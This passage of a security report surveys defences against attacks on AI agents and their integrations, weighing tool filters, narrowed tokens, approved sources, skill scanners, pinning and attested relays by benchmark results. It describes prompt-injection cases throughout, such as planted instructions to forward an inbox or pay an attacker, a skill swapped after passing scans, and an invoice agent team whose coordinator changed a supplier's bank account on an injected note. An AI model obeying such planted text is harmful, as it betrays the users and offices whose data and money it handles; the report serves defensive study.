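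AI products can also contribute to a breach when the theft itself doesn't involve AI. An agent that builds a presentation from someone's files, mail and calendar needs access to all of them, so its maker has a reason to request broad permissions and the user has a reason to click "Allow All". A conventional slide editor needs much less access. Similarly, other software includes LiteLLM because of the demand for programs that can switch between models. In both cases, the popularity of AI products increased the number of valuable credentials available to attackers, who stole them using methods that predate language models.

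## Evidence on removing or narrowing integrations

Companies that didn't depend on LiteLLM were safe when attackers published malicious versions of it. In the Vercel case, the token that the intruder apparently used would have given access to much less if the employee had not granted "Allow All" permissions. Neither protection requires anyone to detect an attack or a model to resist one. An operator can get this kind of protection by removing a service, offering the agent only the tools a task needs, narrowing the permissions on its access tokens, or restricting the sources it reads. Each of these measures also prevents some legitimate work, so a useful test has to count failed ordinary tasks as well as successful attacks.

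### Removing a service

Once an office removes a service, the agent no longer reads the service's content, runs its code or sends traffic through it. The office also has to revoke the access token, because a copied token can keep working after the connection is removed. Any data the supplier already holds stays exposed until the supplier deletes it.

*Breaking the Protocol* compared agents with one to five tool servers, which is close to a direct test of how the number of services affects risk. Attacks succeeded more often when the hostile server was one of five than when it was the only one, so removing honest servers should limit what a hostile one can do. But every setup included the hostile server, so the study didn't measure the main benefit of removing a service, which is that it might have been the hostile one. Most other tests keep every supplier and change only what the agent can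 call, so they provide little evidence about the chance of a takeover.

How much disruption removing a service causes depends on how many tasks use it. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks for agents in three simulated settings. The average shopping task involved 3.90 of the six available applications, so removing one at random would disrupt about 65% of those tasks. The same calculation gives 43% for tasks centred on the code-hosting site GitHub and 61% for everyday errands. An office would probably see less disruption, because the researchers designed their tasks to span several applications and an office would first remove the service it used least.

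An office can remove some services and still do all the same tasks. For example, it can replace a relay with a direct connection to the model provider. This may cost more and offer no fallback when the provider fails, but it removes a party that could read every input and rewrite every tool call, along with any other relays behind it.

### Offering only the tools a task needs

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a widely used benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated mail, banking, travel and chat applications, which it combines with planted instructions to make 629 attack cases. One defence it tested was a tool filter. Before the agent reads anything from outside, the model picks the tools the user's request requires, and software removes the rest. An agent asked to summarize mail would keep the tool for reading mail but not the one for sending it, so it could not follow a planted instruction to forward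 the inbox to a stranger.

With GPT-4o, the tool filter reduced the attack success rate from 47.7% to 7.5%, because many of the user's tasks required only reading, while the attacker's required writing or sending. In 17% of the cases, however, the tools needed for the task were also sufficient for the attack. For example, an agent that needs a payment tool to pay a bill can use the same tool to pay an attacker. The filter can also fail in a long conversation, because an attacker can plant an instruction for the agent to act on later, when another task makes the necessary tool available.

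In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) enforced a similar limit outside the agent's own software. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel whose developers have mathematically proved its main security properties for certain configurations. For each task, Alhindi gave the agent access only to the functions used in the benchmark's own solution. The model could still see the full list of functions, and injected text led it to attempt 2,095 calls to functions it couldn't access, all of which the kernel blocked.

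In a harsher test, a script replaced the agent's model and attempted every call the attacker needed, so the model's own resistance could not help. The kernel still stopped 181 of 248 attacks (73%). Every attack that got through used only functions the task required.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) went further by restricting the values in each call as well as the choice of tool. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out an emailed to-do list, which includes summarizing recent mail and posting the summary to the user's own Slack account. Progent allows Slack messages only to that account. If an injected instruction tells the agent to email the inbox to someone else, Progent blocks the call because none of its rules for the task permit sending email. A language model writes these rules and revises them as the agent learns more. Ordinary code then checks whether each revision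 narrows or widens the agent's permissions, and a person can be asked to approve any widening. Only 6% of revisions on AgentDojo needed such approval.

*PromptArmor* (2025) reports a much less favourable result for the original tool filter. Attacks succeeded in 0.79% of cases, but the agent completed only 18.8% of its tasks while under attack. The benchmark may account for part of the loss. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), some of AgentDojo's planted text overwrites information the task needs, such as the details of a bill, so no defence could make the task completable. But Alhindi's restricted agents completed 43% of their tasks under attack in two of the benchmark's four settings, so the filter probably caused some of the loss.

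Sequeira and Iqbal derive their limits from an agent's earlier successful runs rather than from the current request. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) replayed logs of GPT-4o's runs on AgentDojo to find out which restrictions were worth the disruption they caused. The strictest version, which limited the tools, their arguments and the order of the steps, reduced attack success from 45.7% to 3.3% but flagged 40% of ordinary tasks. Rules about order were the most disruptive. Letting the agent read the user's own data freely didn't make attacks more successful, because the harm came later, when the agent wrote or sent something. Replayed logs can't show whether a blocked agent would have found another way to carry out the attack.

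| Limit | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool filter, *AgentDojo* | 47.7% | 7.5% | No loss when Shavit re-scored it |
| Functions the task needs, Alhindi | 48% | 7% | Completion fell from 68% to 58% |
| Tools and arguments, with free reading, Shavit | 45.7% | 4.3% | 8.8% blocked |
| Tools and arguments, Shi and colleagues | 39.9% | 1.0% | Little change |

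The rows use different subsets of the benchmark and different scoring, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Alhindi calls the ten-point fall in completed tasks statistically insignificant, but with only 37 tasks the experiment could easily have missed a real loss. The benchmark's solutions also give a nearly perfect list of what each task needs, which an office wouldn't have. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that there is no agreed way to evaluate such limits, and recommends counting wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

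### Requests that leave the steps open

A tool filter has to use the request alone to predict which tools the agent will need. That is usually possible in AgentDojo, where only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. Every AgentDyn task requires such a change, and the pages also contain helpful instructions, such as a note at checkout that the customer must log in first.

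Li and colleagues found that defences based on an initial plan, including the tool filter and CaMeL, lost much of their usefulness under these conditions. CaMeL turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads outside data. According to Sequeira and Iqbal, it completed none of the open-ended tasks. Progent's performance also fell sharply, because accurate rules are harder to write for a larger set of tools.

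Open-ended requests are also the most dangerous. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user left to outside content. A standard attack on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a page or message said, compared with 43% to 64% for more specific requests. An office therefore has the most to gain from limits on open-ended requests, although limits are hardest to set for them.

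Ma and colleagues also let an attacker revise its text after learning whether each attempt had worked. Against PIGuard, a classifier that screens incoming text, the attack's success rate rose from 0.0% to 28.0%. Against Progent, which restricts the agent to a list of permitted tools, it reached 7.7%, compared with 52.4% with no defence. An attacker can disguise an instruction by rewording it, but that doesn't add tools to the list. On the AgentDojo tasks, Progent lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by at most seven percentage points.

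A tool filter suits the sales manager's renewal request because the steps are explicit: check the company's name, find last year's terms and send a reply. For a request without explicit steps, such as "Deal with this morning's mail", software could hold back the riskiest tools until they are needed. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, hide a tool for sending mail until a trusted check has confirmed the recipient. On their own benchmark, this stopped every injected call to a hidden high-risk tool, but the protection failed when hostile text could forge the confirmation. The check must therefore rely on the user or verified records, not on an email's claims about itself.

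### Narrowing what a token permits

A tool filter hides the sending tool from the model, but a thief or a hostile tool server that holds the access token may still be able to send mail with it. If the office grants a read-only token instead, the mail provider's servers will refuse to send anything with it, whoever presents it. This protects against stolen credentials and hostile code as well as hostile text, but it doesn't stop anyone from reading the mail.

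Many products request more permissions than they need. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested for outside services with the actions they offered users, and found excess permissions in six cases. ChatGPT's Gmail connection allowed 50 operations when it needed 32, and its connection to Notion, a note-taking service, allowed 32 when it needed 13. Claude's connection to Google's file storage allowed 45 when it needed 27. ChatGPT's Google connections could modify or delete mail and calendar events even though the product offered only reading. A user who relied on the list of features would have underestimated what someone could do with a stolen token. The companies may have changed these settings since.

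Products without AI have the same problem. *OAuthHub* (2026), which analysed 62 applications from Google's marketplace, gives the example of the scheduling service Doodle. Doodle needs to know when a user is free and to create events, but its permissions let it see, download and edit every calendar. Google offers no permission limited to those two tasks, so Doodle fetches full event details and filters them itself. Cao, Meng and colleagues, in *Stateful Least Privilege Authorization for the Cloud*, blame the authorization protocols, which give developers no tools for requesting and enforcing minimal access.

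Even a well-chosen OAuth permission covers a type of operation but not its details, as *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains. A token can permit sending mail without limiting the recipients, so a task that includes sending mail remains open to an attack that changes the recipient's address.

MiniScope asks the user for permissions only when a task first requires them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports similar official advice for the Model Context Protocol, which is to begin with minimal permissions and request more as needed. MiniScope calculates the smallest sufficient set from the service's own permission structure, which added 1% to 6% to running time. When Zhu and colleagues let language models choose the permissions instead, the chosen permissions allowed 1.04 to 2.19 times as many operations on average, depending on the model and task.

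Zhu and colleagues did not measure attack success, and MiniScope can't block a hostile call that the user's permissions allow. AgentDojo offers an indirect estimate of how many attacks narrower access could stop. If 17% of its attacks need only the tools that the task itself needs, the best possible choice of whole tools or permissions would block the other 83%. Fewer than 17% of attacks would then succeed, because models don't obey every injection.

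Permissions also tend to grow. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes tool servers that request more permissions for new features and keep them after those features are removed. An office that narrows a token's permissions will probably have to do it again.

### Limiting search and retrieval to approved sources

An organization can use software to block an agent from web pages outside an approved list, and can index only documents from named authors. This keeps the agent from reading most of the text that strangers can write. *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, recommends this for agents that answer employees' questions about their workplace. Such agents may need only the organization's own websites. The paper gives no test results for the measure.

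Liu and colleagues limited downloads to a list of approved sites and packages, but attackers who knew about the list got around it, in some cases by hosting hostile code on an approved site. Approved websites that let the public post have the same weakness. Excluding such websites would have blocked the comments that Zhang and colleagues planted, but it would also have removed about a fifth of the pages their research agents retrieved. The share of tasks lost could be smaller, since an agent can often find the same fact elsewhere.

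Lists of approved addresses work better when they name particular pages or folders instead of whole sites. They should also cover every address the agent can open, because a web request can carry data out. Shavit found that exempting web requests from checks made attacks more successful, while exempting searches of the user's own mail and files did not. Approved addresses can also leak data. In EchoLeak, the researchers sent data out through a Microsoft service on the approved list.

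The important restriction on a document index is who can add to it. The attack in PoisonedRAG required write access, and most outsiders would lose that access if the office stopped indexing customers' attachments. An intruder with a staff member's account could still carry out the attack, as could the companies that run the index.

### The office assistant, before and after

Suppose the office keeps its assistant but applies all four measures. The changes below are illustrative.

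| Part | Before | After | What the office gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Reached through a relay | Reached directly | Lower prices and a fallback |
| Mailbox | Reads and sends | Reads only, and the manager sends replies | Replies without a person |
| Web search | The whole web | The official company register | News and customers' websites |
| Document index | Includes files from outsiders | Contracts filed by staff | Answers from customers' attachments |
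| Customer records | Reads and changes everything | Reads names, contact details and prices | Updates to records, and requests typed into forms |
| Renewal skill | Written by an outsider | Written by the office | The author's future improvements |

Six of the original twelve kinds of party drop out: the relay operator, the search company, the owners of web pages, outsiders who could add documents, customers who fill in forms, and the author of the skill. The operator of the company register is added, which brings the total to seven. The assistant can still do most of the haulage company's renewal. It finds the message, looks up last year's terms, checks the new name in the register and drafts a letter, which the manager reads and sends.

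By the path count used earlier, the original assistant had 24 routes for data theft (four sources of untrusted text × three private stores × two ways to send data out). The new one has no automatic way to send data out, provided that the window displaying its drafts doesn't load outside images, which Copilot's did. Data can still leave through the manager, because a hostile email can influence the draft and a busy manager may send it without checking every line.

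Anyone who knows the address can still write to the mailbox. An impostor could register a company with a name like the customer's, announce a change of name by email and ask for last year's terms. The assistant would find the new name in the register and, without any injected instruction, might draft a letter that discloses the customer's prices. The manager or a software check could catch this by comparing the sender's address with the one in the customer records.

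Several suppliers also keep much of their access. The company behind the mail tool server can no longer send or delete mail, but it can still copy all the mail its server or token can access, including password resets. The model provider still receives whatever the assistant reads.

For some kinds of mail, an office can keep text from outside senders away from the model. Alhindi built a team of five agents that processed invoices, then sent it an email with a note telling AI assistants to change a supplier's bank account. Only one agent could read mail, but in 23 of 40 runs, that agent and another passed the note along to the coordinating agent. In 7 runs, the coordinator changed the account. Alhindi then replaced the mail-reading agent with a simple program that extracted the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent.

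That approach works for invoices because they have a few predictable fields, but a model has to read something like a customer's letter about a contract. *Twin Agent* (2026) divides the work between an agent that explores untrusted material and one that can act, and allows only short hints to pass between them. It reports far fewer successful attacks while preserving much of the original usefulness. Changing how much the hints may contain adjusts the balance between security and usefulness. The paper does not guarantee that a stronger attack would fail.

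### Cut, check or trust the model

Unit 42 argues that removing unnecessary tools and permissions is the only certain way to prevent an agent from taking harmful actions, since filters for hostile text will always miss some. No text can persuade an agent to misuse a tool it doesn't have. Not connecting a service also means that its supplier has no token to lose. The argument is strongest for services that nobody needs. Removing tools doesn't help in the remaining 17% of AgentDojo's cases, where the task and the attack need the same tools.

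Those cases favour a gateway, software that sits between the agent and its services and checks each call against rules. A gateway can leave useful services connected. It can also allow payments only to accounts on file, and so block what *ToolFence* (2026) calls "within-tool hijacking", in which an attacker chooses the argument for a permitted tool. In tests on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, Sequeira and Iqbal's software blocked 94.3% of injections that would otherwise have succeeded, and allowed 95.1% of ordinary runs. At that rate, an office with 100 ordinary runs a day would have about five wrongly refused.

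A third view is that better models will make most of these limits unnecessary. Ma and colleagues found that a standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. Adding DRIFT, a defence that holds the agent to an initial plan, cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. An office facing only that attack would have lost about a third of its completed work for almost no added protection. In Shavit's small live test of a current agent, no attack succeeded even without a defence. The large reductions in the earlier table come from older models, so they probably overstate how much the same limits would protect a current one.

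However, a model's resistance varies from test to test. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports attack success rates above 90% for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash in one type of agent, although GPT-5 followed none of the injected instructions in the search tests by Dong and colleagues. Limits can also further protect a model that is already resistant. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

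Resistance to malicious text also does not protect against the malicious code and stolen credentials used in the three real attacks described earlier. A gateway helps only partly with those, because it can't monitor what happens on a supplier's own machines. If another company runs the gateway, that company also gains access to everything that passes through it.

The disagreement is therefore partly about which attacks matter most. If the main danger is hostile text aimed at a tool the office needs, a resistant model and a gateway that checks arguments are better than further cuts to integrations, which would make the task impossible. If the main danger is a hostile or hacked supplier, neither defense replaces removing the service or narrowing its token. An office that can't tell which is more likely can start by removing services that no task needs, which has almost no downside under any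 of the three views, and save the strictest checks for calls that send, pay or delete.

### What cutting costs

The most obvious drawback is that the agent can do less work, and approvals take up more of the time it was meant to save. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests for several types of user, and MiniScope had to ask for confirmation in 18% to 60% of cases, depending on how cautious the user was. The users and requests were artificial, but an employee who faced even the lower rate might soon start approving prompts without reading them. A read-only token avoids this problem for sending mail because the agent can't send any, so there is no prompt to approve.

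Some offices will replace an outside service by running the software themselves. They will no longer depend on the service's operator, but they will still depend on the software's developers and their suppliers, and they will become responsible for updates. LiteLLM's malicious releases did not affect customers of its hosted service, but they did reach people who automatically installed the newest version. An office that never updated would also have avoided them, but it would have kept every known flaw in its old version.

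Unit 42 considers a remote tool server run by a trusted organization generally safer than an open-source one on the office's own machines. Its example is Clawdbot, an open-source agent that ran on users' own devices for privacy. Researchers found gateways exposed to outsiders, credentials stored in plain text and excessive permissions. An office should probably host a service itself only if somebody there has the time and skill to maintain it.

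Staff may also replace integrations that the office removes. Clawdbot gained more than 85,000 GitHub stars in a week, which suggests many people want assistants that can act for them. If the office's own assistant can't send mail, a salesperson might connect a personal one that can and give it access to the whole mailbox. The new supplier would then have more access than the one the office removed, and nobody would have reviewed it. Vercel was exposed in a similar way, through an employee's account with a company Vercel had never hired.

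An administrator can block staff from granting outside applications access to work accounts, which would have prevented such a grant at Vercel. The block won't stop someone from pasting a customer's contract into a public chatbot. The incidents don't show how often restrictions lead people to such workarounds, but an office can make them less likely by finding out which tasks a service performs before removing it and giving staff another way to do them.

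## Evidence on inspecting the integrations that remain

After the cuts described above, the office's assistant still depends on seven kinds of outside party. Fully inspecting a dependency means being able to list it, see what it contains, notice when it changes, and check afterwards what it did. Few connections allow all four. The table lists the mail tool server twice because the office could run the software itself or connect to the supplier's machines.

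| Part of the assistant | What the office can see inside | Changes it can notice | What it can check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal skill written by the office | Every file | Any edit | Which steps the agent took |
| Mail tool server on the office's machines | The code and its packages | Any changed file | Calls, results and network connections |
| Mail tool server on the supplier's machines | Tool names and descriptions | A changed description | Calls and results, but not copies the supplier makes |
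| Document index | The documents it holds | Missing or altered passages | Queries and the passages returned |
| Model provider | Published documentation | New versions the provider announces | Inputs and answers |

### Listing the connections

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* describes a bill of materials as a "nested inventory", a list of components and the components inside them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued the guidance itself, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, in July 2026 with agencies from more than a dozen other countries. It replaces a US document from 2021.

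The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published separate minimum elements for AI systems in May. They add to the general ones, which still apply because an AI system is also software. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2026), in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, expects the G7 document to change as AI develops. The G7 guidance is voluntary, but the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, suggests that following it could help companies meet some of their obligations under the EU AI Act, which will be binding once in effect.

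A list of packages would have helped firms that did not know they depended on LiteLLM, but it is less useful for judging what an integration can access or do. Two offices running the same mail tool server could have identical package lists even if one uses a read-only token and the other uses a token that can send and delete mail.

*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes another record for each agent, covering its tools, the data it can reach, its credentials, its memory and the approvals it needs. The record refers to ordinary bills of materials for packages and models. An office can sign the record and compare it with the previous version, so a token that gained permission to send mail would show up before the new version went into use. *MCP Pitfall Lab* would also list each tool's high-risk parameters and whether the tool is a source or a destination for data. *AgentFlow* would add how information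 passes through an agent's memory and which guards protect its most consequential actions.

These records describe an agent's setup but not its behavior under attack, which AgentRiskBOM leaves to benchmarks. They are also new. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, published in April 2026, proposed an entry for each tool server listing its version, its permissions and a fingerprint of its files, but described the idea as a specification with no prototype or ratified standard.

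How complete an inventory is depends on how the office searches for integrations. A list of Vercel's suppliers would have missed Context.ai, but a list compiled from the access tokens granted in Vercel's Google Workspace could have included it. An office can also search staff machines for installed skills and tool servers.

Even a complete list of connections usually names only the direct suppliers, as the SkillBOM survey found for remote services. The office can ask the company behind its document index who supplies the embeddings and who hosts the servers, but it will have few ways to check the answer. It can also use the contract to require notice of changes.

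### Tracing what an agent's code can do

An office that builds its own agent, or uses an open-source one, can get part of the inventory from the code. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) presents AgentSecGraph, a program that finds places where an agent's code could run a command, open a file, use the network, control a browser or call an outside tool.

A list of the operations that tools perform is a poor guide to danger. Cui gives the example of three tools that all run a command on the user's machine. The first puts the agent's input straight into the command. The second replaces that input with a fixed value beforehand, so hostile text can't affect the command. The third uses the agent's input but checks it against a list of permitted values.

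AgentSecGraph tells such cases apart by tracing each operation's values back through the code to their sources. It then looks for guards, such as a list of permitted values, a restriction on file paths or a login check. The design also allows for recording the permissions with which the operation runs. AgentSecGraph produces a small graph for each operation, with links to the relevant lines of code.

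Cui ran AgentSecGraph on 67 public agent projects. The run took 50.8 minutes on a laptop and found 23,866 sensitive operations. The tool traced an input to 41.15% of them and found a possible guard for 12.88%. It found a possible guard for 51.29% of file deletions but only 1.37% of calls to external tools, which agents use to reach most connected services.

The 1.37% may understate how many of these calls are protected, because a guard could be in the outside service or in code that the analysis can't follow. AgentSecGraph traced an input to only 11.28% of the calls. It follows values only within a local stretch of code, and less reliably in JavaScript and TypeScript than in Python. It recovered no privileges in this run because it records only those that the source code makes explicit. An agent's permissions often depend on the token it receives when somebody installs it, so an office would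 still need the list of tokens.

Cui also reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours in controlled tests. One was a confirmed vulnerability and one was awaiting disclosure. The other 20 did not qualify as vulnerabilities under the conditions tested because of protections or limits on their use. These were selected cases, so they don't show what share of the 23,866 operations is dangerous. In a separate test on nine cases, the graphs preserved 91.1% of the context a reviewer would want, compared with 20.0% for a plain list of operations. That test did not measure how many flaws the graphs reveal.

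### Testing the skill scanners

Scanners are the usual way to check what a skill contains. Some match files against known suspicious patterns, and others have a language model judge the instructions. A sandbox goes further by running the skill in isolation and recording what happens. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills.

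| Method | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor (Microsoft) | 26 | 17 |
| YARA pattern rules | 73 | 49 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a small language model | 68 | 40 |
| Researchers' system, reading the skill only | 54 | 21 |
| The same, with pattern matches | 28 | 3 |
| The same, with sandbox evidence | 63 | 5 |
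| The same, with both | 68 | 5 |

The existing scanners either missed most of the malicious skills or flagged more than half of the harmless ones. Harmless skills contain many of the same patterns as malicious ones because ordinary development work also involves downloading packages, reading keys and contacting outside services. OSS-Detect-Backdoor raised nearly twice as many alerts per harmless skill as per malicious one.

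Sandbox evidence improved the researchers' system the most. They had Claude Opus 4.8 try each skill for up to five minutes, with instructions to skip anything dangerous and record what it skipped. An instruction to upload a password file could count as evidence even though the upload never took place. The comparison with Cisco's scanner is less clear, because the researchers' system used a much larger language model for its final judgments.

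If one skill in 100 were malicious, about one in 11 of the full system's alarms would be genuine, compared with one in 61 for Cisco's default scanner. These estimates are rough, partly because the test included only 60 harmless skills, so the system's true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 18%. Also, two-thirds of the skills labelled harmless in the researchers' whole collection came from a public list that they had not checked for malicious entries.

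The same product can have very different detection rates in different tests. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), Cisco's local scanner caught 6.5% of malicious skills and flagged 0.4% of harmless ones, whereas Truong-Le and colleagues' figures correspond to 91% and 55%. The tests used different skills and different rules for turning alerts into a verdict. Truong-Le and colleagues classified a skill as malicious after a single alert, because that setting had worked best on their development set. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same setting. *MaliciousSkillBench* also tried other settings, but none made a scanner strong on both measures.

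### What a registry's badge is worth

Most people who install a skill never run a scanner themselves and rely on the scan results a registry displays. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, studied ClawHub, the public registry for the OpenClaw assistant, where 77.86% of the 65,175 skills listed in June 2026 had no stars and no comments. For those skills, scan results are often the only sign that they have been examined at all.

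ClawHub displayed results from three scanners: one based on a language model, one that analyses code, and VirusTotal. All three gave a clear result for 61,990 skills, but they disagreed on 23,702 of these (38%). At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, but all three flagged only 446. An office that rejected every skill flagged by any scanner would reject 39% of the 61,990, while one that rejected only skills flagged by all three would reject less than 1%.

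To find out which results were right, two reviewers with experience in software security judged 180 skills without seeing the scanner results, then settled their disagreements. The language-model scanner had flagged about 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention, VirusTotal 25% and the code analyser 22%. The reviewers found a concern in an estimated 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

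That last figure covers everything the reviewers flagged as needing a human check, including poor handling of private data, so it is not a rate of hidden malware. The reviewers drew their sample from just 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archived copy from March, so the percentages may not hold for the whole registry.

The scanners also seem to look for different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports that VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that ClawHub had labelled malicious. SkillSpector, a scanner that uses a language model, raised advisories for only 6.8% of those skills, but for 75.3% of the skills labelled suspicious. As Xiong and Zhang point out, the labels were also automated, so the comparison doesn't establish which scanner was right. *Context Matters* (2026) also found low agreement among five scanners on 27,111 skills from another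 marketplace, Skills.sh.

### A skill that changed after its scan

The security company AIR built a test skill to see whether such checks would stop it. According to The Hacker News (2026), the skill offered to build a landing page with Stitch, Google's design tool. AIR submitted it to a skill collection with about 36,000 GitHub stars. The maintainers accepted it within days, which made the skill look as popular as the collection. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

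The skill's files contained no harmful code. They told the agent to install a Stitch software kit by following instructions at stitch-design.ai, a domain belonging to AIR, not Google. At first the link led to Google's real documentation, and every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only emailed the user's address to AIR, but a malicious one could have done anything the agent had permission to do.

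AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody has confirmed that number, and AIR has a commercial interest in it because it is launching a managed marketplace for skills. Whether the method works doesn't depend on how many agents the skill reached. The Hacker News reports that three weeks earlier Trail of Bits, another security company, had bypassed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and the three scanners used by Skills.sh. Trail of Bits noted that an attacker can keep revising a package until it passes.

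A public scan record supports part of AIR's account. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026) shows a pass, dated April 23, for a skill with the same name and linked domain. The scanner detected the link but described stitch-design.ai as the vendor's domain and the download as a standard setup step. Checking who owned the domain might have exposed the problem before AIR changed anything.

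Running the skill in a sandbox before the switch would probably not have helped, because the agent would have fetched the genuine documentation. The Hacker News notes that Anthropic's documentation warns about skills that fetch outside pages for this reason. An office can review linked instructions as part of the skill, save the reviewed copy, and block the agent from fetching the live page.

### Pinning and reviewing updates

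The office pins a tool or skill by recording a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, when it approves the file. Its software then loads the file only if the hash still matches. A version label is a weaker pin, as the Trivy attack showed. Pinning AIR's skill would have prevented changes to the text of the link, but not to the page it opened.

Pinning an integration to a version is useful only if somebody examines the next version before updating the pin. Kan and colleagues' tests of hostile updates suggest both reviewing the code and running it in isolation, though an attacker can still get past both.

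Waiting is an easier precaution. An office that ignored every release less than a day old would not have received the malicious versions of LiteLLM, which PyPI quarantined after about two and a half hours. But waiting works only if somebody else installs the release first and finds the problem, as happened with LiteLLM. If everyone waited a day, finding malicious releases would depend much more on researchers and automated scans.

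Pinning and waiting also delay fixes. If a supplier fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, a seven-day wait leaves the office exposed for another week. The office could exempt security fixes from the wait, but an attacker can describe a malicious release as a security fix.

The workload is manageable for a small office, though not trivial. An office with 40 pinned components that each change once a month has to make 480 decisions a year. If Truong-Le and colleagues' full system checked every update and had the same false-alarm rate as in their test, it would wrongly flag about 40 updates a year, and a person would have to look into each one.

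Much less of a remote service can be pinned. The office can hash the tool descriptions that a server sends and disconnect if they change. This would catch a "rug pull", but it would also flag many harmless edits and miss new code behind an unchanged description and address.

### Logs and signatures

The office can check what a service did by logging every tool call with its arguments and results. Logging only the tool names is not enough, because in an attack like Invariant Labs' mail demonstration, only the recipient's address would look wrong.

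The most useful record usually comes from a system other than the one under suspicion. Users of postmark-mcp, for example, had to check their mail logs for the stolen copies. Sometimes the office has no such record, as in ShadowLeak, where the data left from OpenAI's servers. A full log also contains copies of private mail and records, so it needs as much protection as the mailbox.

Detecting whether a relay changed an answer in transit requires a signature from the model provider, as in the scheme Luo and colleagues built, because a log kept at the agent's end can't reveal the change.

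### Relays that prove which code they run

Xie and colleagues designed a relay called AEGIS that needs no help from the provider and hides the traffic from its own operator. It uses an enclave, a region of a computer that the processor isolates from all other software, including the operating system. Only the code that handles the agent's requests and the model's answers runs in the enclave. Billing, account selection and user management stay outside.

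The relay's operator publishes the enclave's source code so that anyone can build exactly the same program from it. In a process called attestation, the hardware hashes the program it has loaded and signs a statement containing that hash and the enclave's encryption key. A small program on the user's machine checks the signature, compares the hash with the expected one, and refuses to send anything if they differ. It also checks that the operator has entered the same version in a public log, which makes it hard for the operator to show one customer different code from everyone else.

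Once the check succeeds, the user's machine encrypts each request so that only the enclave can read it. The enclave gets the choice of account from the operator's software and forwards the request unchanged to one of a few destinations written into its code. In the researchers' tests, AEGIS blocked four attacks that an ordinary relay could carry out: rewriting tool calls, swapping software packages, tampering only under chosen conditions and collecting credentials.

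| Measurement | Median added time |
|---|---|
| Small request through an ordinary relay with the same code | 3.7 ms |
| Small request through AEGIS | 5.7 ms |
| 1 MB request through AEGIS | 52 ms |
| 4 MB request through AEGIS | 183 ms |
| Opening a session, once | 12 ms |

For small requests, the enclave therefore adds about 2 milliseconds. Requests to real providers took about a second, and even an assistant that called its model 30 times for one task would be delayed by less than a fifth of a second in total. Long documents and images add more delay because the machine has to encrypt every byte again and carry it across the boundary. The researchers measured the timings in the table with a local stand-in for the model provider, but in their tests with real providers, response times varied by far more than the relay's delay.

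Attestation proves which program is running but not that it is harmless, so somebody still has to read the code. Xie and colleagues kept the trusted part to 851 lines to make this practical. When they planted ten faults in a test copy, the coding agent Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. The result is encouraging for such a small program, but a remote mail tool server would be harder to check this way because it usually does far more than pass data along unchanged.

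The operator can still see the size and timing of each message. Earlier research showed that an observer can reconstruct some of a streamed answer from these alone, and a relay operator is in an unusually good position to do this. The design also does not protect against physical attacks on the hardware. Xie and colleagues chose not to pin the providers' encryption keys, because each routine key change would have stopped the relay until they rebuilt the enclave program and published its new hash.

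The protection also covers only one relay. OpenRouter, one of the three destinations tested, is itself a relay, and attestation at the first relay does not verify how the second handles the traffic. Each further relay would have to run in attested hardware too, which the prototype does not support.
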